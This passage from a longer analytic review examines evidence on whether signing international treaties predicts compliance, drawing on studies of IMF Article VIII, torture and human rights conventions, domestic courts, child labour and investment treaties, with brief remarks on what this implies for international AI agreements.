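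Simmons and Hopkins then asked how much of the fall from 27 points to 13 came from hidden selection. Von Stein had made several changes at once, so they tested them one at a time, looking at countries one year past their last restriction. Switching from logit to probit, both standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, lowered the estimated effect from 26 points to 22. The treatment of time mattered more. Simmons had used a smooth curve to describe how the risk of new restrictions fades, while von Stein used separate adjustments for the first two years. With von Stein's approach to time, Simmons's model gives 12.4 points, almost the same as the 12.9 Simmons and Hopkins got when they reran the selection model.

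They also ran von Stein's model with the hidden correlations fixed at zero, which removes only the correction for hidden selection. The effect was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it, so hidden selection accounts for about 3.5 points of a 14-point difference.

Simmons and Hopkins's reply weakens von Stein's explanation for the smaller figure, but it doesn't restore the larger one. They regard both treatments of time as reasonable, so a reasonable choice can halve the original estimate. The 13-point estimate is also imprecise. In their rerun, the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.5 to 28.5 points, which includes both no effect and Simmons's 27.

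### Comparing signatories with similar states

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year windows. In 66 of these, a country signed in the fifth year, so the window covered the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. Another 1,634 windows without a signature could serve as comparisons.

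Most of these were poor comparisons. Simmons and Hopkins estimated each country's chance of signing, known as a propensity score, from its economy, politics and past restrictions. The score averaged about 43% for signatories and 2% for the others. They therefore paired a signatory with a non-signatory only if both had restrictions in the same number of the four preceding years and had similar propensity scores. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data.

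They also tried to measure the political will that von Stein had treated as hidden. A government that wants an open economy should show it in other ways, for instance by allowing capital to move freely or by joining the GATT. The paired groups were similar on both measures.

In the year of signing, signatories were 17.7 points less likely to restrict than their partners, although the 95% interval (−0.7 to 35.6) just includes zero. In the following year the difference was 24.2 points, with an interval from 3.9 to 43.1. The second estimate is close to Simmons's original figure, but its interval is so wide that the true effect could be below von Stein's 13 points or well above 27.

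Matching cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured. Suppose a new finance minister decides in January to lift restrictions on payments, does so in March and accepts Article VIII in June. The comparison country had the same record up to December but no such minister. With matching, the whole difference between the two countries would be counted as an effect of the treaty. This sequence is quite plausible because the IMF's practice was to admit states only after they had lifted their restrictions. In one version of the paired data, 66% of the signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed, so many of them must have changed policy at about the time they joined.

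The paired signatories were also unusual in that their rate of restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the years before signing, while the rate for all signatories fell to 31%. We therefore learn little from the estimate about countries that had changed their policies well in advance. Each window ends one year after signing, so we also can't tell from the estimate whether the effect lasted.

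Hidden causes are less of a problem for a forecaster. If two countries have the same record and only one signs, 24 points is a direct but imprecise estimate of how much better the signer will behave.

### Splitting the 50-point gap

Subtracting an estimate of constraining from the raw gap of 50 points leaves a rough figure for screening:

| Estimate | Constraining (points) | Left over for screening (points) |
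|---|---|---|
| Simmons, two years after the last restriction | 27 | 23 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching, one year after signing | 24 | 26 |
| Simmons, main model | 18 | 32 |
| von Stein, first year without restrictions | 13 | 37 |
| von Stein, later years | about 0 | about 50 |

Leaving aside the last row, constraining accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of the gap.

These figures are not strictly comparable. The raw gap is an average over all years, including years when a country had already gone decades without restrictions. The estimates in the first four rows apply to the period soon after a country lifted its restrictions or signed, when the commitment seems to matter most. Splitting the gap exactly would also require the effect on states that signed, but von Stein estimated the effect that signing would have had on an average non-signatory. For countries that had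 restricted in the past year, Simmons and Hopkins calculated from her model that the effect was 14 points for signatories and 10 for non-signatories. If that difference is real, pressing a holdout into signing would have less effect than signing had on existing members.

Averaging the yearly effects over a longer period would shrink the share due to constraining, since the effects fade to almost nothing, but it could understate what the treaty did. On the smallest estimates, 24 out of 100 non-signatories return to restrictions a year after last having them, compared with 11 out of 100 signatories. The 13 extra signatories that avoid a relapse then enter years in which relapse is unlikely for any country, partly because, as Simmons notes, governments dismantle the offices that ran the controls and businesses adapt to open payments. Their later compliance would count as no effect in a year-by-year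 comparison, even though they might have relapsed earlier without the commitment.

### When a new government inherits the commitment

Von Stein predicted that signatures offer little protection once conditions change. This can be tested because governments lose office and their successors inherit their treaties. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, measured changes in national preferences by shifts in the executive between left and right. Like Simmons and Hopkins, they matched signatories with similar non-signatories, but they used a search algorithm to make the two groups as alike as possible.

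They found that Article VIII constrained states less after a shift from right to left, though it still had a significant effect. If signatures merely reflected the preferences of the governments that gave them, the effect should disappear when a government with different preferences took over. The result therefore supports the view that the treaty itself constrains states to some extent. It also suggests that a signature becomes a weaker predictor of compliance once the government that signed leaves office. AI commitments raise the same problem when governments change.

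It doesn't rule out screening altogether, because some of the hidden causes may belong to the country rather than its government. For example, a country with powerful exporters might be more likely to accept Article VIII and less likely to restrict payments, whichever party governs. A new government would face the same exporters as well as the same treaty. Von Stein later examined domestic pressure in a study of child labour.

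### False positives in ratification studies

The dispute over Article VIII raises the more general question of how often studies of this kind find effects that don't exist. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) ran a placebo test of this in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*. They took 94 models from 16 published studies of outcomes that have little or nothing to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They then added one variable to each model, membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the GATT.

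At the significance threshold Chaudoin and colleagues used, chance alone should have produced an apparent effect in about 10% of the models, but membership had a statistically significant effect in 34%. For example, it seemed to raise life expectancy by about 2%. Since trade might conceivably influence some of these outcomes, they repeated the exercise with the Convention on Trade in Endangered Species, which requires licences for trade in certain plants and animals. The rate of false positives was similarly high, and membership appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1%. The usual statistical corrections did not reduce the problem, and some created new false positives.

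The most likely explanation is that countries that join treaties differ from other countries in many ways that standard datasets don't capture. This should lower confidence in any single study that reports an effect of ratification. Suppose such studies detect a real effect 80% of the time, and an observer starts out thinking a treaty is as likely to work as not. If studies wrongly find an effect 10% of the time, a positive result raises the chance that the treaty works to 89%. If they wrongly find one 34% of the time, it raises the chance only to 70%. The 34% includes apparent effects in both directions, so the rate of falsely favourable results could be lower. But Chaudoin and colleagues suspect that real ratification studies do worse than their placebo tests, because the countries most likely to comply are also the most likely to ratify.

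They recommend sensitivity tests, which estimate how strong hidden causes would have to be to explain away a result. The version they adapt compares hidden causes with measured ones. A finding is fairly safe if the hidden causes would need to be three times as important as everything the researcher measured, and fragile if they would need to be only half as important. This comparison means little, however, if the researcher measured things that barely matter, because hidden causes could easily be many times more important than those. For Article VIII, one of the most useful things to measure would be the IMF staff's view of whether each country was ready to sign, because that judgement helped determine which states joined and was also a forecast of which ones would comply.

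## Human rights treaties: democracies and autocracies after ratification

In the IMF data, Simmons found no detectable difference in compliance between democracies and autocracies after she accounted for other factors. Most of what scholars know about regime type and compliance comes from human rights treaties. There are many of them, governments of every kind have joined them, and monitors have published yearly reports on nearly every country's behavior for decades.

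International penalties for breaking human rights treaties are weak. Hathaway (2007) points out in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* that no state would threaten to torture its own citizens because another state had tortured theirs, so states can't enforce these treaties through the kind of retaliation that supports trade agreements. Hathaway studied the Convention Against Torture, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the convention on discrimination against women. All three require members to report to a United Nations committee, and states often ignore even that duty without consequence. If members of such a treaty behave better than other states, either something within those countries makes them comply or the better-behaved states were the ones that joined.

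Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui report that by 2000 the average state had ratified 80% of the available human rights treaties. Researchers therefore have few non-members to compare with members.

### Ratification and worse practice

Researchers measure abuse by converting the yearly country reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International into scores. The Political Terror Scale runs from 1, where torture is rare, to 5, where leaders accept no limits on repression. The CIRI index, named after the political scientists Cingranelli and Richards, scores torture and other abuses separately on a three-point scale.

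Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better human rights ratings than those that hadn't. But when Hathaway controlled for other influences on a country's record, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected, especially for regional treaties.

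Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), using scores for government repression from 1976 to 1999. Ratification did not improve practice and sometimes went with more repression. They argue that governments ratify for show. But practice was better in countries with more links to international civil society, so they don't conclude that the human rights movement as a whole had failed. Their 2007 follow-up, *Justice Lost!*, found that joining the torture convention had the least effect in autocracies that already tortured heavily.

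An average effect can hide opposite effects in different countries. If ratification cut abuse by 10% in half of all countries and raised it by 10% in the other half, a study of the average would find nothing. Neumayer's *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (2005) therefore let the effect vary:

effect of ratification = a + b × (level of democracy)

Neumayer did the same for civil society, measured by how many international non-governmental organisations a country's citizens take part in. Ratification rarely had an effect in all countries. It was typically associated with improvement in more democratic countries and in those with a stronger civil society. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, it had no effect or was associated with more violations. Hathaway likewise reported in 2007 that fully democratic members of the torture convention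 tortured less than they would have outside it, while undemocratic members tortured more.

The puzzle remained in later work with better comparison groups. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2012) describes a 2010 study in which Hill matched members of the torture convention and the civil and political rights covenant with similar non-members. Ratification was still associated with less respect for people's physical safety.

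This pattern could have several causes. Ratification might shield an abusive government from criticism. Governments whose human rights records were already more likely to worsen might be the ones that ratify. Or monitors might have applied stricter standards over time, in which case some of the apparent deterioration isn't real.

### Why autocracies join

In Hathaway's account, a government deciding whether to ratify a human rights treaty considers whether anyone at home can enforce it and what its collateral consequences will be, meaning how other states, organisations and individuals will react. A bad human rights record gives a democracy a reason not to ratify, because its judges and legislators may force it to change, but gives no such reason to an autocracy without independent courts, which expects little enforcement.

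Democracies with reported torture are common. Hathaway's data contain 1,051 yearly observations in which monitors reported some torture in a democratic state. If these states are more reluctant to join, then domestic enforcement affects which democracies join as well as how they behave afterward, and democratic members have a better record partly because abusive democracies stay out.

Joining the torture convention has only minor consequences for an autocracy, which explains why torture doesn't deter it from joining. But this doesn't explain Hathaway's finding that autocracies that tortured more were *more* likely to join, or why so many autocracies stayed out. Of 129 autocratic regimes in office between 1985 and 1996, 74 never belonged to the convention.

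*Political Institutions and Human Rights* (Vreeland, 2008) offers an explanation for why dictatorships that torture more are also more likely to join the torture convention. Where a dictatorship bans all rival parties, few people dare to oppose it openly, so it has less occasion to torture. Where it tolerates several parties, people have some room to criticise the government, and it tortures those who go further than it will accept. The same parties have enough influence to extract small concessions, such as joining the convention. In this account, torture and membership occur together because both result from limited political competition. When Vreeland controlled for the presence of parties and other factors, the link between torture and joining was no longer statistically significant.

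Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, a draft of a 2011 article, raise two objections. First, when Vreeland added the controls, the estimated link between torture and joining became less certain but not much smaller. That loss of certainty can occur simply because torture and opposition parties tend to occur in the same countries. Second, they ask why an opposition would use its influence on a treaty that doesn't constrain the government. The statistical objection seems stronger, because an opposition party might well want a promise it can quote later, even if it doubts that the government will keep it.

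### A model in which the worst torturers sign

Hollyer and Rosendorff's own explanation is that some autocrats sign *because* they intend to torture, and want their opponents to know it.

Their argument requires that membership carry some risk for a ruler who tortures. The convention obliges a member state to prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer found on its territory, so a fallen dictator has fewer safe places to go. Britain's Law Lords, for example, decided that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, could be extradited to Spain for offences committed after Britain ratified the convention in 1988. Prosecutions like this are rare, but the model only requires that a ruler think one possible.

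Rulers in the model differ in how costly they find repression, and the opposition cannot observe this cost. The ruler first decides whether to sign. The ruler then chooses an amount of repression, t, while the opposition chooses how much effort, e, to put into removing the ruler. The ruler's chance of staying in office is

t / (t + e)

With 30 units of repression against 10 of effort, for example, the ruler survives 75% of the time. In the basic version, signing multiplies the ruler's loss of utility from each unit of repression by k.

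Hollyer and Rosendorff reason that only a ruler who can repress easily will accept this extra burden. A signature therefore shows the opposition that the ruler is tough and that its efforts are less likely to succeed, so it reduces them. The ruler can then repress somewhat less, but still represses. A ruler who refuses to sign looks weak and faces more opposition. If k is below 1.5, every ruler signs and the opposition learns nothing. If k is very large, no ruler signs. They conclude that only tough rulers sign at values in between.

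The basic version has a flaw. Let R be the value of holding office and c the ruler's cost per unit of repression. A ruler who represses at all, and who responds as well as possible to the opposition's effort, can expect a payoff of

(√R − √(c × e))²

Signing multiplies a ruler's cost, c, by k and lowers effort, e. A ruler gains from signing if k times the new effort is less than the old effort, regardless of c. Tough and weak rulers therefore want to sign under the same conditions, so the model can separate them only if every ruler is indifferent between signing and not signing.

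An extension in the same draft avoids the problem by having signing harm rulers only after they lose office. Suppose rulers value office at 10, and those who sign and later fall lose a further 4 through prosecution. If signing raises a tough ruler's chance of staying in office from 80% to 90%, the ruler gains 1 and expects to lose 0.4, so signing is worthwhile. A weak ruler whose chance rose from 40% to 50% would also gain 1 but, being more likely to fall, would expect to lose 2, and so does not sign.

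In this version, signatories also have a reason to fight harder to keep power, because losing it has become more dangerous. Hollyer and Rosendorff call this the commitment effect, and it increases torture. A discouraged opposition makes less effort, which reduces torture. Because these effects oppose each other, the change in torture after signing is not a clean test of the theory.

Screening works in the opposite direction here from the IMF case. In the earlier model of ten states, a higher expected penalty kept out states that planned to cheat. Here the penalty makes a signature evidence that the ruler will break the promise. Suppose that 50% of heavily torturing autocracies sign, compared with 40% of other autocracies. By the earlier formula, a signature then multiplies the odds of good behaviour by 0.8, lowering a 50% chance to 44%.

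### Evidence on survival in office

If the theory is right, autocrats who sign should last longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on the same 129 regimes, counting each leader's time in office as one regime. They used a Cox model, which estimates the risk that a leader who has lasted until a given moment loses office then. With controls for torture, parties, population and other factors, signatories faced about half the risk of non-signatories. The estimate is imprecise, and in one version its 95% confidence interval ran from a 6% to a 72% reduction in risk.

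Twenty-one of the regimes had inherited the treaty from a predecessor, so their membership was no evidence of their own resolve. With these regimes excluded, signatories faced a little over a third of the risk that the others did, which fits the theory. But when Hollyer and Rosendorff looked at ratification instead of signature, the estimate was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

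Hollyer and Rosendorff's 2012 article extended the analysis to twenty human rights treaties, protocols and declarations. They estimated that about 15 in 100 autocrats who had ratified none of them would lose power in their fifth year, compared with 9 in 100 of those who had ratified half.

The simplest rival explanation is that tough rulers both sign treaties and survive, and that signing makes no difference to how long they last. Hollyer and Rosendorff acknowledge that their survival tests can't separate this from an effect of the signature, so they looked for signs that the opposition backed down. In the year after signing, deaths in civil wars fell by roughly 500 to 600 on low estimates of the toll and 1,500 to 2,100 on high ones. Few countries were at war when they signed, so these figures depend on a handful of cases, but a second method less sensitive to individual cases also showed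 a decline. Most of their 28 estimates for strikes, riots, demonstrations and other unrest, based on reports in the *New York Times*, also showed a decline, but only two, both for strikes, were statistically significant. None of this shows that opposition leaders noticed the signature or drew the conclusion the model depends on.

Chad shows why the theory is appealing and why it is hard to test. Idriss Déby joined the torture convention in June 1995 while using torture against armed opponents. The next year, Chad's score on Hathaway's five-point torture scale fell from 4 to 2. Several rebel groups made peace in 1997, and Déby was still in power when Hollyer and Rosendorff wrote in 2010. But Déby also introduced a new constitution and held an election in 1996, and either might have influenced the opposition more than the treaty did.

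Signing might also be part of a bargain in which the government promises less torture and the opposition promises less resistance. Hollyer and Rosendorff object that the treaty does not bind the opposition, and that weak rulers would gain most from such a deal, whereas the governments that sign are the heavy torturers. Simmons suggests in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that insincere governments may be short-sighted or misjudge the consequences of signing. This is hard to rule out, and if true, it would make their signatures uninformative rather than threatening.

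All of these explanations assume that heavy torturers sign more often, but the evidence for that depends on the measure. On the CIRI index, autocrats who later ratified the torture convention had tortured more than those who didn't. On the Political Terror Scale, which covers repression more broadly, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Hollyer and Rosendorff note that Goodliffe and Hawkins found no difference, and neither did Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007). It is safer to conclude that an autocracy's signature is not evidence that it tortures less, and may be weak evidence that it tortures more.

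### Estimating preferences from treaty records

All these studies share the problem von Stein raised about the IMF, because nobody can directly observe how willing a state is to accept a treaty. Lupu proposed a way to estimate this willingness in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013).

The method comes from research on legislatures, in which political scientists place legislators on a scale based on who votes with whom. Lupu treats each treaty as a vote and each state's decision to join as a yes. States that join many of the same treaties end up close together on the scale, and Lupu uses a state's position to estimate its preferences.

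For example, two countries might have the same income, regime type and record on torture, but one has joined most other human rights treaties and the other almost none. An ordinary matching study could treat them as comparable. Lupu's estimates would show that the first was already much more likely to join the torture convention, so the second is a poor guide to how the first would have behaved if it had not joined.

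When Lupu compared states with similar estimated preferences, those that had ratified the convention on discrimination against women still respected women's rights more. The torture convention and the civil and political rights covenant had no significant effect. These results suggest that some treaties appear beneficial largely because states already willing to comply are the ones that ratify them, but that this is not true of every treaty. The apparent harmful effect of the torture convention also disappeared, which counts against the view that ratification makes torture worse.

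Lupu's method works less well for insincere governments, because a dictator who joins ten treaties for show will look much like a government that believes in them. If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right, some autocrats join precisely because they reject what the treaty requires, and their treaty records would then be misleading about the preference that matters. The method is more convincing for states that expect joining to burden them in some way, which according to Hathaway are mainly democracies.

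### Whether monitors became stricter

The scores for torture and repression come from reports whose standards may have changed over time. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that changing standards explain why human rights seemed not to improve in 35 years, despite the spread of elections and better monitoring. Monitors now have more information, look in more places, and count as abuse some acts that earlier reports left out.

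Better monitoring can make abuse appear to rise when it has fallen. In a hypothetical case, a country commits 100 abuses in 1980, and monitors record 30 of them. In 2000 it commits 60, and monitors record 48. Abuse has fallen by 40%, but the recorded total has risen by 60%.

This matters for treaties because states rarely leave them. A country's years as a member nearly always come after its years as a non-member, in a period of stricter reporting. A before-and-after comparison would therefore make the treaty look harmful even if it had no effect. Hollyer and Rosendorff mention that closer attention to new members could add to the problem, but they knew of no evidence for it.

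Fariss uses a statistical model to estimate a country's true respect for human rights, which can't be observed directly, from many sources at once. The model allows the standard behind the yearly reports to shift over time. Records of mass killings, which researchers can revise as evidence emerges, provide a steadier reference point. Fariss (2017) used these corrected scores in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* and found that ratification was associated with more respect for human rights, reversing the earlier result. The finding held across several measures of respect and model specifications.

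Critics doubt the correction more than the idea behind it. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) showed that the model gives great weight to rare mass killings and little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. The improving trend stayed the same when they replaced the data on common abuses with random numbers, but disappeared when they counted every type of abuse equally. This is a serious objection for studies of the torture convention, because the corrected scores may largely reflect a decline in massacres, and a government can stop massacring people while still torturing prisoners.

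Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, tested for shifting standards without relying on Fariss's model. They trained software to predict a country's score from the text of its State Department and Amnesty reports, and found that the relationship between text and score had changed over time. They then ran an experiment with the team behind the Political Terror Scale to check whether the academics who assign the scores had caused this by reading the reports differently from their predecessors. They found no sign of such a bias, and concluded by elimination that the change entered earlier, when monitors gathered information and wrote the reports. They could not test this directly, because nobody has a full list of real abuses to compare with the reports. The result supports Fariss's claim that the older scores are biased, but doesn't show that his correction is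 the right size.

The early finding that ratification makes things worse is therefore unreliable. Fariss's positive result isn't an estimate of what treaties achieve either, because we can't tell from better scores how members would have behaved outside the treaty. Shifting standards are less of a problem when comparing countries in the same year, so they are unlikely to explain the whole contrast between democracies and autocracies. These comparisons still need care, because monitors have much better access to some countries than to others.

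### What a signature suggests for each kind of regime

Hollyer and Rosendorff cite an estimate by Powell and Staton that 83% of signatories to the torture convention violated some provision in an average year, and 42% did so systematically. A forecast that a new signatory would comply fully would therefore usually have been wrong. Regime type is more useful for predicting whether a signatory would do better than it had before, or better than similar states that had not joined.

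A democracy's signature is a modestly good sign for later compliance. Democracies abuse human rights less to begin with, those with bad records have some reason to stay out, and most studies that separate regime types find better behaviour among democratic members. It is less clear how much of this the treaty causes, given Lupu's results for two of the three treaties. Scholars also disagree about which democracies change most. Neumayer finds that the benefit grows with the level of democracy, while Simmons finds small improvements mainly in countries that are still becoming democratic. Both could be partly right, because a stable democracy may keep its promises reliably but have little left to improve.

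Autocracies with some political competition are the hardest to predict. If Vreeland is right, the parties that pushed the government to sign are also the reason it tortures more than a one-party state does, so its record may be worse than that of autocracies that never signed. But those parties, and any independent organisations the government tolerates, can also cite the treaty to challenge the government. Neumayer's findings on civil society suggest that this sometimes helps, probably through courts and public mobilisation. Such a state will probably violate the treaty, but it is more likely to improve gradually than a closed autocracy.

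A closed autocracy's signature is nearly worthless as evidence of future compliance, and the government's past conduct is a much better guide. Estimates of the effect range from none to somewhat worse behaviour, and more optimistic ones rest on disputed measures. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that autocracies' scores on Hathaway's five-point torture scale fell by half a point after they signed, but the fall was only marginally significant, and the CIRI index showed no clear change. The regime categories are also imprecise, because Hollyer and Rosendorff count some countries with multiparty elections as autocracies if the ruling party has never lost power.

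Other kinds of agreement may give autocracies stronger reasons to comply. A government that breaks a trade or arms agreement harms its partners, who then have a motive to watch it and the means to retaliate. An autocracy can face that threat even if it has no independent courts. Its poor record on torture is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat a limit on weapons, or on AI training that other states regard as dangerous. Hollyer and Rosendorff's account of signing as a threat is also unlikely to apply to such agreements, because it depends on domestic opponents who fear repression and on a treaty that exposes rulers to prosecution after they lose office.

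The better record of democracies on human rights treaties may extend to other kinds of agreements, but not automatically. Morrow also found that ratification mattered more for democracies in the laws of war, where armies can retaliate. But torture has identifiable victims who can go to court or to the press, while a secret breach of an arms agreement may leave no citizen with a complaint, and voters may even approve of it. So whether a democracy's signature is worth more than an autocracy's depends on whether anyone at home has the standing, the information and the desire to object.

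## Enforcement at home: courts, legislatures and organised citizens

Other governments rarely retaliate over human rights abuses, so most of the pressure to comply with a human rights treaty has to come from people inside the country. Ratification can help them apply that pressure. Victims may be able to sue under the treaty, legislators vote on it or on the laws that carry it out, and campaigners can hold the government to its public promise.

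These kinds of pressure need different institutions, which don't always occur together. Some states hold competitive elections but have weak courts, and a few have effective courts without competitive elections. The difference matters most for unpopular people, since majorities that feel threatened often tolerate repression. (Researchers have mostly used experiments to study whether voters punish leaders for breaking agreements.)

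### Courts that victims expect to work

Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, try to explain why so many governments ratify the torture convention and torture anyway. In the year they ratified, 81% of ratifying states had at least one reported case of torture, as did 78% of the democracies among them. A single reported case is enough to put a state in this group, but these governments can hardly blame circumstances that changed after they joined.

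In their model, a government faces a citizen who might attack it. The government decides whether to ratify and whether to repress the citizen first. Repression has a price of its own. A government that refuses to ratify also loses international standing, and so does a member whose abuses come out in court. A victim sues only if

chance that the courts are effective > cost of suing ÷ value of what a court could restore

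Below that threshold nobody sues, so the government can ratify, repress and keep its good standing.

Suppose the citizen has resources worth 0.25, on a scale where the government's are worth 1. An attack would use them up, and repression would destroy them. An effective court would restore 0.2 and suing costs 0.05, so victims sue only where the courts have more than a 25% chance of being effective. If repression costs the government 0.3 and lost standing costs 0.2, it behaves as follows:

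| What an attack would take from the government | Weak courts | Effective courts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Ratifies, doesn't repress | Ratifies, doesn't repress |
| 0.4 | Ratifies and represses | Ratifies, doesn't repress |
| 0.6 | Ratifies and represses | Stays out and represses |

In the first row, the citizen would lose more by attacking than they would gain, so the government faces no threat. In the second, effective courts raise what the government loses by repressing from 0.3 to at least 0.5, so it tolerates the attack instead. In the third, the threat is large enough that the government represses despite that loss, but it avoids a treaty that its own judges would enforce. Powell and Staton put the United States in the third group, because it ratified the torture convention only with reservations that tied the definition of torture to its own constitution.

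They tested the model on data from 1987 to 2000, using five measures of how effective a country's courts are. One is the share of a country's money held in banks rather than in cash. People leave money in a bank only if they trust someone to enforce the bank's obligations, and a coder's opinion of the government's human rights record can't distort the figure. On this measure, going from weak to effective courts lowered the chance that a state had both ratified in full and tortured systematically (at least 50 reported cases in a year) from 63% to 44%. With a commercial rating of law and order, the chance fell from 68% to 49%. Seven of their ten estimates of this kind were statistically significant.

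Powell and Staton also predicted that effective courts deter abusive governments from ratifying, but only one estimate in ten was statistically significant. Effective courts were associated with less torture in every version of the analysis but had no clear link with ratification. Powell and Staton concede that scholars should be less certain of theories like theirs that predict such a link. The link may be unclear partly because a government can ratify and then never pass the law that lets its judges apply the treaty, which protects the government about as well as not ratifying. The data do not record whether governments did this.

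The probability of ratifying and torturing therefore fell mainly because torture fell. Effective courts probably reduce torture whether or not a state has joined the convention, so these results don't isolate what the treaty adds. They still suggest that forecasters can use the effectiveness of a country's courts to help identify which signatories will comply. Elections, which Powell and Staton measured separately, were also usually associated with less systematic torture, but with a greater chance of ratifying in full.

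### What a victim can prove

Even independent judges need evidence to enforce a treaty. Lupu's second study from 2013, *Best Evidence*, considered this problem in examining the civil and political rights covenant from 1981 to 2007. It found that courts helped to make the covenant effective for freedoms such as speech, assembly and religion, but not for protection from torture and killing. Torture is harder to prove because it usually happens out of sight, the only witnesses may be the officials responsible, and a criminal conviction requires a high standard of proof. A government that closes a newspaper or bans a march does so openly, often in writing.

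This is compatible with Powell and Staton's finding that effective courts are associated with less torture. Judges may deter torture through ordinary criminal law, and the treaty may add little. Lupu's reasoning suggests that courts could more easily enforce a duty to publish an AI safety report than a limit on what a company does inside its own data centre.

### Child labour and the reluctance of democracies

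Civil rights are also an awkward test of domestic enforcement because they partly define democracy, so a democracy may respect them without any fear of judges or voters. In *Making Promises, Keeping Promises*, von Stein (2015) therefore studied a right that doesn't define democracy, using the International Labour Organization's 1973 Minimum Age Convention, which prohibits child labour. A democracy where many children work would find the convention hard to comply with, but it has the institutions to enforce it.

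Her data covered 139 countries over 30 years. Among countries with high levels of child labour, the more democratic ones were less likely to ratify, but child labour fell significantly after democracies did ratify. Non-democracies ratified regardless of how many children worked, and ratification made no meaningful difference there.

In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, von Stein compares two democracies, Canada and India. When Canada ratified the child labour convention in June 2016, its labour minister reassured businesses that nothing would change, because the country had virtually no child labour. India had a great deal of it and was still refusing to ratify despite pressure from campaigners, though it did so the following year. Canada's ratification was an excellent predictor of compliance but probably changed nothing. Ratification could make a difference in India,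 where it took more than forty years to secure.

If von Stein is right, a signature is more informative where people at home can enforce the agreement. Where enforcement is weak, signing may follow the pattern in the earlier example, in which 90% of future compliers and 80% of future violators signed, and a signature raised the chance of compliance only from 50% to 53%. Where enforcement is strong, governments that expect to fall short have reason not to sign, as do some that would probably comply but want to avoid lawsuits over doubtful cases. If only 40% of future compliers and 5% of future violators sign, a signature raises the chance of compliance from 50% to 89%.

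A refusal can also be less damning where domestic enforcement is strong, but only because some states that would comply stay out too. With these figures, a refuser has a 39% chance of behaving well, compared with 33% where enforcement is weak. If strong enforcement deterred only violators from signing, and 90% of compliers still signed, the refuser's chance would be about 10%. In either case, a refusal is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a democracy that stays out may be taking the treaty more seriously than an autocracy that signs.

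Selection could explain the improvement among democracies, as von Stein argued about the IMF, if governments ratified when they were already building schools and inspecting workplaces. It could even explain the contrast with non-democracies. If ratifying is risky for a democracy with many working children, the democracies that ratify will mostly be committed reformers, whereas autocracies of every kind will join. Von Stein's statistical correction for selection may not fully remove this difference.

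### Between signature and ratification

A government that signs may never get the treaty through its own legislature. Bilateral investment treaties offer a good record of this because there are so many. They promise legal rights to companies that invest in the partner country, and most let those companies take the host government to arbitration, but only once both sides have ratified. *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, published by the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, reports that about 600 signed treaties, almost a quarter of the total, had not entered into force by the end of 2007. Only half of all signed treaties had both ratifications within two years. Some of the 600 were recent and would have come into force later, so the share that failed for good is smaller than a quarter.

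In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2013) studied what delayed the ratification of more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties. Countries took longer to ratify when their constitutions set a higher bar for legislative approval, and when more people in the political system could block a change of policy. Partners with shared political interests ratified faster, but those with cultural ties did not.

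Governments sometimes sign treaties that then stall before ratification. Haftel and Thompson suggest that some governments can't find out beforehand what their legislatures will accept. A government is more likely to misjudge the opposition where politics is opaque or where it has few staff to gather information. Consistent with this, treaties came into force sooner in democracies, in countries with stronger law and order, in those that had usually ratified past treaties, and in those with larger economies and higher government spending. Although democratic checks on the executive slow ratification, the openness of democracies helps governments avoid signing treaties they can't get ratified.

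Governments may also change their minds. Ye (2016), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, argues that after signing a treaty, states keep revising their estimate of what it will cost them as they watch the claims that investors bring under such treaties. This resembles the earlier case of a state that finds compliance more burdensome after it signs, except that a state that hasn't yet ratified can decline to go further without breaking the treaty's rules.

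An observer who knows only that a state has signed should therefore estimate both its chance of ratifying and its chance of complying once it has ratified. If these are 75% and 80%, the chance that it will do both is 60%.

Signatures can also influence the people who decide on ratification. *Signaling by Signature* (Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward, 2016) models legislators and others who can block a treaty but don't know how important the issue is. Members of a parliament may know little about the chemical a treaty would restrict, and may suspect their own government of signing for prestige. If several well-informed governments have publicly signed the same text, members have better reason to think the problem is serious. In data on 126 environmental agreements, states were more likely to ratify when the signatories included countries with high levels of general or issue-specific knowledge.

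A rival explanation is that well-informed countries sign the better treaties, which legislatures would approve anyway. The signal would also be weaker if the governments had copied one another instead of judging the issue separately. But if Hugh-Jones and colleagues are right, a signature can make other states more likely to commit themselves, even when it is poor evidence of what the signatory will do.

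### Democracies and softer texts

A government that fears enforcement at home can stay out of an agreement or join one that is harder to break. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, looked for this second response in 213 global environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000. They classed a treaty as hard law if it had at least three of four features: a means of enforcement, monitoring, precise targets or provisions, and a procedure for settling disputes. About half, 104, qualified. The convention on persistent organic pollutants has all four features, while the United Nations framework convention on climate change has only monitoring and dispute settlement.

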